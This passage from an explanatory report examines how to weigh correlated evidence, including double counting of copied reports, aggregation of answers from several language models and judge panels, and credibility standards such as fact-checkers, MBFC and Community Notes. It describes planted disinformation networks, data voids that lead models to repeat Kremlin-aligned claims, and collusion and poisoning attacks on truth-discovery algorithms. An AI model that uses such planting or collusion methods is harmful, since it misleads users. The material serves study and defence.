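If ρ is 0, three reports count as three, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. At ρ = 0.6, three reports count as 1.36 and ten count as 1.56. Adding more reports can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 1.67 in this case. In the council example, S3 and its copies would start with fewer votes than S1 and S2 if ρ were above 0.25, so a rough estimate of ρ can be enough to change the answer.

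Bara tested the effect with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from a memo. With one estimate per company, ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time did so 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, ranges calculated as if the estimates were independent were much too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26 percent of the time. Ranges that allowed for the shared memo contained it at least 85 percent of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, treating them as independent was correct, and the two methods performed equally well.

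In practice, ρ is hard to find because the text of the reports isn't enough to determine it. Suppose two sites are each right 70 percent of the time, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and both sites print an identical "yes". The probability that "yes" is correct is 0.70 if one site copied the other, but 0.845 if they worked separately. The reports are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both.

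Similar wording is a poor guide to where reports came from. Bara used software that groups reports by similarity and counts the groups. Changing how the evidence was presented moved the average count by 1.4 groups, while a fourfold change in the number of original sources moved it by only 0.04. Provenance records are better evidence, but two reports with no recorded source in common may still depend on an unrecorded one, and a source can falsify its record to appear independent.

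### Telling a model to count each source once

A simple way to prevent double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this by telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source. They used yes/no questions with a known correct probability. Each question had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. They varied how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated, and the prompt included this correlation and the other figures needed to calculate the correct probability.

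They calculated in advance how far two fixed rules would be from the correct probability, measured as the average squared difference:

| Correlation | Effective number of three agreeing reports, by the formula | Exact number for these yes/no reports | Error if each source counts once | Error if every report counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
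| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.030 |

The formula slightly overstates the value of yes/no reports because their errors are not normally distributed. Counting each source once is correct only when the reports are perfect copies. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and all six reports are "yes" with independent errors. The correct probability of "yes" is then 0.976, but counting each source once gives 0.775.

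At zero correlation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 questions. Their answers without it were already almost exactly right, so following it increased their average squared error by 0.044. The instruction reduced GPT-6 Luna's average squared error by 0.014, although Luna's answer matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 questions. Without the instruction, Luna's answers were too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them in the right direction. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction made its answers less accurate at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and more accurate at 0.6 and 1.

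A gentler note was safer. It stated that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid overcounting or undercounting them. It almost never made the four models' answers worse, and its largest average loss was 0.0002, but it helped less than the strict rule in some cases where a model was overcounting.

Real prompts rarely state the correlation. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus 5.5 gave almost exactly the correct probability in 319 of 998 questions, compared with all 998 when it had the figures. (The two runs took place at different times and through different services, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.)

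A builder who doesn't know the correlation can still test the instruction by asking the model questions with known outcomes, with and without the instruction in the prompt. Each answer's score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The prompt with the lower average score is better for that model. A builder who checked only whether each model followed the instruction would have ranked Opus 5.5 and Sol above Luna, although Luna was the only one of the three that the instruction helped at zero correlation.

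### Planted networks and gaps in coverage

Some groups deliberately repeat a claim in many reports, hoping that search tools and models will treat them as independent sources. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a covert group of websites that repeat Russian state claims. The network may have little direct effect on which sources AI assistants cite. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. When answering in Russian, the assistants cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions.

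Citations to hostile sources did not increase before the election. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The answers were generally factual. Citation counts can't show whether the network affected the models through their training text.

Planted sites are more likely to influence a model's answer when little else has been written about the subject. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. About 70 percent of each model's 128 relevant answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. GDI chose topics where it expected this problem, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions.

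Discounting copies doesn't help when no other sites cover the subject. If ten planted sites make a claim, counting them as one source still leaves the claim unopposed. The system also needs a rule for weak evidence, such as declining to answer or telling the user that all ten reports seem to come from one source.

False material can also appear on sites that look respectable. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026, in Ukrainian) describes a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin. Just over half explicitly rejected them.

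### Collusion and earned trust

Colluding sources agree on a false claim without copying each other's text. Each can write its own article, with its own quotations and details, so tests of wording and novelty do not detect the collusion. This is why removing copies had almost no effect on the colluding sources in the experiment with real articles.

A method that looks for shared mistakes can detect colluders however they word their answers, but only if they make many of the same mistakes. Dong and colleagues simulated an attack on a group of 25 honest sources, only five of which were independent. The attackers all gave the same false answer to the targeted question. On the other questions, one attacker answered with a chosen error rate, and the rest copied some or all of its answers and filled in any others at random.

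| Attackers' behaviour on other questions | Attackers needed to plant one false answer |
|---|---|
| Copy everything, whether the copied answers are right or half wrong | More than 1,000 |
| Copy 80 percent from an attacker that is half wrong | About 500 |
| Copy 50 percent from an attacker that is half wrong | 6 |
| Copy 80 percent from an attacker that is always right | 4 |

The algorithm easily recognised attackers that copied everything. It failed against six that copied only half their answers, because they looked independent, and against four whose other answers were mostly accurate. Planting five false answers took more than 700 of the mostly accurate attackers, because each shared mistake made the copying easier to detect. Planting 50 took fewer than about 100 of the attackers that copied half their answers.

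An accurate record can also give a single source enough weight for its lie to be believed over other sources. Suppose a new site answers 98 routine council questions correctly, then lies about the sale of the car park, and S1 and S2 contradict it. With the usual estimate, the site's reliability before the lie is 99/100 and its weight is 4.60. S1 and S2, at 8/9 each, have a combined weight of 4.16, so the new site outweighs them. Even if an auditor exposes the lie, the site's weight falls only to 3.90.

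Capping every source's reliability at 0.95 would reduce the site's weight to 2.94, so S1 and S2 would outweigh it. The cap would also reduce the weight of an honest specialist with an excellent record. Scoring important or disputed questions separately addresses the problem more directly, because accuracy on routine questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions where the source has a reason to lie.

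*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes attacks on truth discovery for numerical answers. The attacker adds false workers to a crowdsourcing system and uses an optimisation program to pick the values they submit, aiming for the largest possible error on the targeted questions. A test that adds only careless or random sources will therefore underestimate the damage a deliberate attacker could do.

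Defending against collusion requires evidence from outside the articles and the table of claims. Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, ownership registers and publication times, as journalists do. Two newspapers with the same owner should not count as two confirmations, even if neither copied from the other.

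## Combining answers from several language models

Developers often put the same question to several language models and combine the answers, or use a panel of models to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. In both cases, the conflicting sources are models. Crowdsourcing methods suit this case because the questions often have fixed options, every model can answer every question, and nobody has to extract claims from articles. But most of these methods assume that sources make errors independently, whereas language models often make the same mistakes.

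*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

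Builders can add to the problem by running one model under several prompts and counting each version as a separate voter.

### Thirteen agents on five base models

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested truth discovery on a pool of this kind. It had 13 agents, where an agent is one way of running a model. Some answered directly, some took the majority of five attempts, some played a persona such as a skeptic, and some used retrieved documents. This is how they did on 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

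| Base model | Number of agents | Accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43.4–48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 75.6–82.5% |
| Mistral | 1 | 63.1% |
| Phi 3.5 | 1 | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 1 | 61.3% |

The largest group is therefore the weakest. The agents also answered 160 easy science questions (SciQ), 160 harder ones (ARC-Challenge) and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which uses popular misconceptions as wrong answers.

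Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, starts from the version of the Dawid–Skene model with one reliability r per source and adds a weight w for each agent:

w = 1 / number of agents in its group

Each Llama agent gets a weight of 1/6 and each Qwen agent 1/4, so each group counts as one vote when its members all agree. A builder can group the agents by base model or, if the base models are unknown, by how often their answers agree. On the MMLU questions, both methods gave the same groups.

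BP-TD then alternates between two updates. For a question with n wrong options, the first update scores each answer by adding up, over the agents that gave it,

w × ln(nr / (1 − r))

This is the weight from the Bayesian methods multiplied by w. (BP-TD averages the logarithms over a range of plausible values of r instead of using a single estimate.) The scores determine how probable each answer is. The second update re-estimates each agent's reliability:

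r = (α + total probability of the agent's answers) / (α + β + number of questions it answered)

Here α and β set the starting reliability. If both are 1, this is the usual estimate of a track record, with partial credit for uncertain answers.

Every agent starts with the same reliability, so the logarithm is the same for all of them and the first pass is a weighted vote, in which the answer with the largest total w wins. If every w is 1, this is an ordinary majority vote. Suppose all six Llama agents answer A, the Qwen agents and Mistral answer B, Phi answers C and Gemma answers D. Majority vote chooses A by six votes to five, while the weighted vote chooses B by a total weight of 2 to 1.

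Counting a group of models as one vote is correct only if its members are perfect copies, as is also true of several reports from one news source. BP-TD keeps some information about disagreements within a group by dividing the group's vote. If four models choose one answer and two choose another, the first answer gets two-thirds of a vote and the second gets one-third. On MMLU, this method was right 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for a rule that gave each group's whole vote to its majority answer.

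### Why Dawid–Skene failed

These are the average accuracies on held-out questions:

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| BP-TD with every weight set to 1 | 51.3% | 96.9% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen using labels for half the questions | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

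BP-TD's gain over majority vote was statistically significant only on MMLU. BP-TD still beat majority vote on 10,000 MMLU questions, but by a smaller margin, 70.7 percent to 67.4 percent.

Almost all of the gain came from the discount. A single weighted vote with the discount scored 71.7 percent on the 160 MMLU questions, and further passes did not improve on that. Without the discount, further passes reduced accuracy from 62.4 percent to 51.3 percent.

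The six Llama agents caused this. Dawid–Skene's answer matched their most common answer on 98.8 percent of the questions, and that answer was right only 47 percent of the time. Dawid–Skene rated them as more reliable because they agreed with each other, as it did with the three council sites that made the same mistakes as each other. The correlation between its ranking of the agents and their true accuracy was −0.62, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. The correlation was 0.94 for BP-TD with groups based on answers. BP-TD's ranking is the main benefit of the later passes, and it is useful to someone who wants to audit the agents or decide which to keep.

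To check that the algorithm worked, Berti-Equille simulated 13 agents with independent errors and accuracies from 30 to 92 percent. Dawid–Skene scored 99.2 percent, BP-TD 98.3 percent and majority vote 97.8 percent. BP-TD scored slightly lower than Dawid–Skene because it discounted agents that agreed only because they were both right.

Looking for shared mistakes, as copy detection methods for websites do, did not solve the problem. In another test, Berti-Equille added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each ARC question. Once they formed the majority, the algorithm treated their answer as correct and so detected no mistakes. Accuracy fell to about 46 percent, compared with 86 percent when BP-TD was given the information that the added agents shared a base model, and 72 percent when it inferred the group from how often the agents agreed.

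### When the largest group is right

The original pool favoured BP-TD because its largest group was weak. Berti-Equille therefore formed 713 smaller pools from the same agents and tested them on each question set. On MMLU, BP-TD beat majority vote in 98 percent of the randomly chosen pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of 10 percentage points. It lost in 84 percent of those whose largest group was the most accurate, with a median loss of 3 points. The pattern was the same on ARC, but on TruthfulQA BP-TD lost in most pools of both kinds.

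Adding slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full pool had a similar effect. With ten copies, majority vote rose from 61 to 81 percent on MMLU because the copies were usually right. BP-TD stayed at about 71 percent because it counted the copies as part of one group.

A builder with no labels would need another way to tell whether BP-TD will help or harm their pool. Berti-Equille tried two possible signs: how often the largest group's answer matched that of the other agents, and how often BP-TD changed the majority's answer. Given one pool that BP-TD helped and one that it harmed, the first sign would correctly identify the pool it helped 53 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On 10,000 questions like those from MMLU, using BP-TD could mean about 320 more correct answers or 300 to 500 fewer, depending on the pool.

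### What 20 labels can do

Choosing the agent that got the most answers right on 20 labelled questions beat every method of combining answers on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the chosen agent averaged 80.5 percent, and five labelled questions were enough to beat BP-TD. On SciQ, where nearly every agent was right, the choice of agent made little difference.

Twenty labeled questions give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of about 9 points for an agent that is right 80 percent of the time. They were enough here because all four Qwen agents were much more accurate than the others, and choosing any of the four gave at least 75.6 percent accuracy. If several agents were almost equally good, 20 questions could not reliably identify the best, but choosing the wrong one would also reduce accuracy less.

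Other uses of the labels worked less well. Giving BP-TD the correct answers to between 1 and 20 percent of the questions changed its accuracy on the rest by at most 2 points. Using ten labels to set the agreement threshold for grouping the agents gave 66.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 71.3 percent for an automatic rule that needed no labels. Improving on that rule took about 40 labels.

All the agents were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they had probably seen some of the questions in training. Berti-Equille suggests that larger commercial models may duplicate each other less, but other studies have found strongly correlated errors among them too.

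### How many votes a panel is worth

The formula for the effective number of reports that share part of their evidence also applies to a panel of models, with ρ as the average correlation between the models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer that most of 100 people gave counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

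When all nine judges on a panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 percent, while its best member scored 71.8. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Dawid–Skene and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors.

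Many of these questions were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Judges from different companies were almost as correlated as those from the same company, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, so grouping the judges by company would not have helped much.

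Stronger judges can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on pairs of chatbot replies, using two collections in which the better reply was known:

| Panel | RewardBench: effective votes | RewardBench: accuracy of majority vote | PKU-SafeRLHF: effective votes | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
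| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The small models made different mistakes from the large ones, so adding them doubled the number of effective votes on RewardBench. But the three strongest judges were still the most accurate panel there, because they made few mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the strongest judges had only a small advantage, the mixed panel did best. The number of effective votes measures only how much the judges duplicate each other, so it isn't enough for choosing a panel.

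A panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Replacing some of a panel's strongest members with weaker ones can also help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The researchers used the correct answers to find these replacements, so the same method would not work without labels.

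The average correlation is also a poor guide to how often every model is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. No vote or other rule for choosing among their answers could therefore score above 94.8 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1 percent of the problems.

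### Estimating accuracy from pairs of answers

Some newer methods estimate each model's accuracy from second-order statistics, which describe how one model's answers relate to another's. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses these statistics to calculate the log-odds weights without labels.

Suppose three models answer yes/no questions and their errors are independent. If two of them have accuracies x and y, they agree either because both are right or because both are wrong, so

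2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

Three models give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies if each model is better than chance. Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, models 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and models 2 and 3 on 56 percent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For model 1, (2x − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so its accuracy x is 90 percent. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80 percent for model 2 and 60 percent for model 3.

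This calculation can rank the wrong model first even when the models' errors are only slightly correlated. If models 2 and 3 share a few more errors, so that they agree on 62 percent of questions instead of 56, model 1's estimated accuracy falls to 78 percent and model 2's rises to 92. The error correlation between models 2 and 3 is then only 0.15, compared with 0.39 in Kohli's panel.

Ai and colleagues fit these accuracies to the answers of larger groups of models. They also propose a rule called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which takes each answer's votes and subtracts the number expected if the models had answered differently. They estimate this number from how the models' answers usually correlate.

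With one strong model from each of four families, the fitted weights scored 90.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 89.3 for majority vote and 91.0 for the best single model. On two other data sets, the fitted weights beat both majority vote and the best single model by about 0.5 to 1.5 points. They beat majority vote in 47 of 48 tests across different combinations of models and data.

Berti-Equille's pool of related agents was much harder for these methods. Inverse Surprising Popularity scored 63.9 percent on MMLU, close to majority vote's 62.4. A version that estimated the weights from those answers scored 58.7 percent. On TruthfulQA, both scored at least about 10 points below majority vote. Berti-Equille had to write the code from the published equations, so the original code might have given somewhat different results.

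Other methods model the dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between two judges can count for more or less than their separate votes added together. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate the quality of a reply from other things that influence many judges at once, such as its length. Without labels, it usually relies on the assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence. A large group of agents that make the same mistakes would violate that assumption. CARE scored 58.0 percent on Berti-Equille's MMLU questions and 68.3 percent on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA score was the highest of any combining method, but its lead over majority vote was not statistically significant.

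### Choosing a method by the number of labels

A builder without labels should list the base model behind each agent and look for outside evidence of which models are strongest, such as published scores on similar questions. If the largest group is probably weaker than the rest, a single weighted vote with one vote per group is a good choice. If the largest group is probably the strongest, majority vote is safer, and using the strongest model alone may be better still. If the builder can't tell which case applies, labelling a few questions is a better use of time than trying more algorithms. Dawid–Skene is a poor choice for a pool with many versions of one model.

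With about 20 labeled questions, the builder should test every agent and use the best one. Drawing these questions at random from those on which the agents disagree helps, because a question they all answer the same way can't show which agent is better.

With 100 or more labels, it is worth comparing the best agent, majority vote and a discounted vote, using some of the labels to set up each method and the rest to score it. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose among four voting rules on each of eight fact-checking data sets, and their procedure chose plain majority vote every time. An accuracy of 80 percent measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a lead of one or two points is no reason to prefer a more complicated method. The builder should also count the questions that every model gets wrong. If every model gets the same ten questions in 100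 wrong, choosing among their answers is unlikely to do much better than 90 percent, and any further improvement must come from another source, such as a document or a person.

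## Choosing the standard that reliability is measured against

How well labelled questions measure reliability depends on their labels, and someone has to decide where those labels come from. Methods that estimate a source's reliability from its agreement with other sources avoid this decision. But sources can agree and still be wrong, as when three council sites share a mistake. Agreement may also be the wrong standard for a system's users, who may want the system to follow official guidance or avoid taking sides.

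*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems that gather and pass on knowledge should fit both individual and collective norms about what counts as knowing something. These norms can conflict. A builder can measure a source's reliability against the facts, a chosen set of authorities, or what people who usually disagree will all accept.

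### One question with three answers

Suppose the town council's rules require two votes before it sells land, but it sold the car park after only one. The district auditor approved the sale without reading the minutes. The mayor's supporters say the council followed its rules, and her opponents say it didn't. S1 reports that the council broke its rules, and S3 reports that it did not.

| Standard | Did the council break its rules? | Site that gains |
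|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes | S1 |
| Conformity with the auditor | No | S3 |
| Acceptability to both groups | Neither answer. Both groups might accept "The auditor approved the sale, and the minutes record one vote." | Neither |

If S4 and S5 reprint the auditor's statement, an agreement-based method also favours S3, although nobody chose the auditor as the standard.

Accuracy is the obvious standard when sources disagree about the price of the car park, because anyone can check the contract, but there may be nothing to check when they disagree about whether the council should have sold it.

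### What 20 labelled questions can tell

To measure accuracy, a tester collects questions that a person can answer from original records, then counts how often each source was right. Twenty such questions were enough to choose a good agent from a pool of language models, but they give only a rough estimate of any one source's reliability.

Suppose a site gets 16 of 20 right. A common 95 percent range for its reliability, the Wilson interval, is

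(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the range is 0.58 to 0.92. On the log-odds scale, the site's weight could be anything from 0.34 to 2.43, a sevenfold difference. The range includes both 0.6 and 0.9, the reliabilities of the weak and strong council sites, and a score of 16 is only 2.6 times as likely from a site at 0.9 as from one at 0.6. Narrowing the range to about 5 points either side takes roughly 250 questions, and a builder who wants separate figures for budgets and planning needs that many for each.

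Wrong labels add a further error. If a share e of the labels on yes/no questions is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the site's own, a site of reliability r will on average score

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

If the site is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9) and 5% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.05), the site scores 0.86. But if the site and the labeler relied on the same press release, they will make the same mistakes and the score will be too high. Labels should therefore come from records that the tested sources did not supply.

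Some questions have no record of the correct answer. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Did COVID-19 leak from a lab?" and proposes measuring how much a model tends to agree with trusted publishers instead.

### Conformity with trusted publishers

Trusted source alignment is a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on controversial or uncertain questions. For their trusted publishers, Bashlovkina and colleagues chose fact-checking organisations that had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles and passed its yearly assessment. They collected 20,871 claims that these organisations had reviewed. The verdict was "false" for 12,515 and "true" for 1,710. The other 6,646 fit neither label, often because they mixed true and false statements, so the main test left them out.

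Each model received each claim as a yes/no question, preceded by the date of the review and the country, since both can affect the answer. For example, the claim that both female prime ministers have been Conservatives was true in Britain in 2019 and false in 2023. The table shows the results for three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
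|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% | 85% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% | 76% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% | 78% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns. The smallest model would have ranked first on ordinary accuracy, because it answered "no" to almost everything and most of the claims were false. Scoring news sites against fact-checks raises the same problem, since fact-checkers mostly pick claims that turn out to be wrong.

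The models are old, but the method still works for any model or source. However, it measures conformity to trusted publishers, which make mistakes, as Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't identify a source that is more accurate than the publishers. If they are wrong about one claim in 20, a source that is always right scores 95 percent and a source that copies them scores 100.

### Comparing models with credibility ratings

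Other studies use authorities that rate whole outlets instead of single claims. The best known are NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on editorial standards and transparency, and the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2023, later updated with newer models), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news websites, showing them only each site's domain name. They compared the results with a list that combines six sets of human expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that two raters put the sites in the same order. On the sites that every model rated, the models' average correlation was 0.79 with each other and 0.50 with the combined expert ratings.

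The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they were trained on some of the same text. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

To measure political skew, the researchers subtracted the expert rating of each site from the model's rating. By default, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. When prompted to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. When prompted to identify as Independents, five showed no significant skew and the other four showed a weaker skew to the left.

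In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave three models the text of each outlet's homepage as well. The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), covers six models and 2,286 sites. The models flagged 85 to 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also flagged about a third of the reliable ones, and all six models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues think the models may have learned to associate right-wing vocabulary with misinformation because the two often occur together in training text.

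Reading the homepage made little difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the web address alone, and GPT-4o mini had 0.79 and 0.77. Much of the models' agreement with NewsGuard seems to depend on what they already associated with the site's name.

A newer comparison includes the public. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on 27 American and 20 German outlets. These are the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets:

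| | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| MBFC | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

Republicans tended to trust outlets less when MBFC rated them higher, although with 27 outlets the correlation was not statistically significant. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that a model may look left-leaning only because it agrees with the experts. That can't explain the skew in the earlier study, because Yang and Menczer had already subtracted the experts' ratings.

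The models' low correlations with the public should be treated with caution because the prompts used a "factual reporting" scale for the comparison with MBFC and a "trustworthiness" scale for the comparison with the public. The models may have answered the two questions differently. If Mixtral had given the outlets the same ratings in both comparisons, its correlation of 0.84 with MBFC, and MBFC's 0.77 with Independents, would mean that Mixtral's correlation with Independents had to be at least 0.3. The reported correlation is 0.08. A builder who asks a model to rate "credibility" should therefore define the word.

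The high correlations with MBFC may also reflect memorization. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC by name 88 times in its explanations, so its training data probably included the ratings or descriptions of them.

### What a credibility rating contains

Matching the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is useful only if they measure what the builder wants. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratings are one person's opinions, and notes that the site calls its method "not a tested scientific method". Other researchers describe MBFC as a team of professionals with clear rules.

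MBFC's published rules base its credibility rating on more than accuracy. An outlet gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for political balance and up to 2 for traffic, plus 1 if it has existed for ten years. It loses 1 or 2 points if its country restricts the press. An outlet needs six points for a "high" rating.

MBFC can give different ratings to two young outlets in a free country that have the same "high" factual record (3 points) and medium traffic (1 point). An outlet slightly left or right of centre earns 2 more points, for a total of 6 and a "high" rating, while one clearly left or right earns only 1 more, for a total of 5 and a "medium" rating. MBFC's separate factual score is closer to a measure of accuracy, but a tenth of it still depends on one-sidedness.

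Yang and Menczer cite a comparison in which six sets of ratings largely agreed, so switching to another rating service may not change much. The agreement is less reassuring if the raters share assumptions about what makes an outlet respectable.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) designed the algorithm that chooses which notes to publish. It selects notes that appeal to groups with different views, an approach called bridging, and uses no answer key or list of authorities.

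The algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, h is the rater's general tendency to approve of notes, and i is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's is g, and their product is large when the two are on the same side. Without using anyone's politics as an input, the algorithm finds the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large values. This method, called matrix factorisation, summarises a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column.

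*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty rates as 0.15 for h and i and 0.03 for f and g. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness, so a note gets a high i only if viewpoint can't account for its support. X publishes a note when i reaches 0.40. Notes count as unhelpful when i falls below a limit that published accounts put at −0.05 or −0.08, and the rest need more ratings.

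Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety of them have f = 1 and ten have f = −1. For simplicity, let μ be 0.3 and h be 0, and ignore the penalties.

| | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Overall | g | i | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B | 81 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 88% | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |

For note A, the equations are 0.3 + i + g = 1 and 0.3 + i − g = 0, which give i = 0.2 and g = 0.5. Note A would win a majority vote, but the bridging algorithm rejects it because viewpoint explains the difference between the two groups' ratings, and the remaining i of 0.2 is too small.

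X's system represents viewpoint as a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses only one dimension to avoid fitting noise, and expects to add more as the data grow. A note can therefore win support from both sides of the main political divide but still divide people along other lines, such as region or religion.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage of Community Notes

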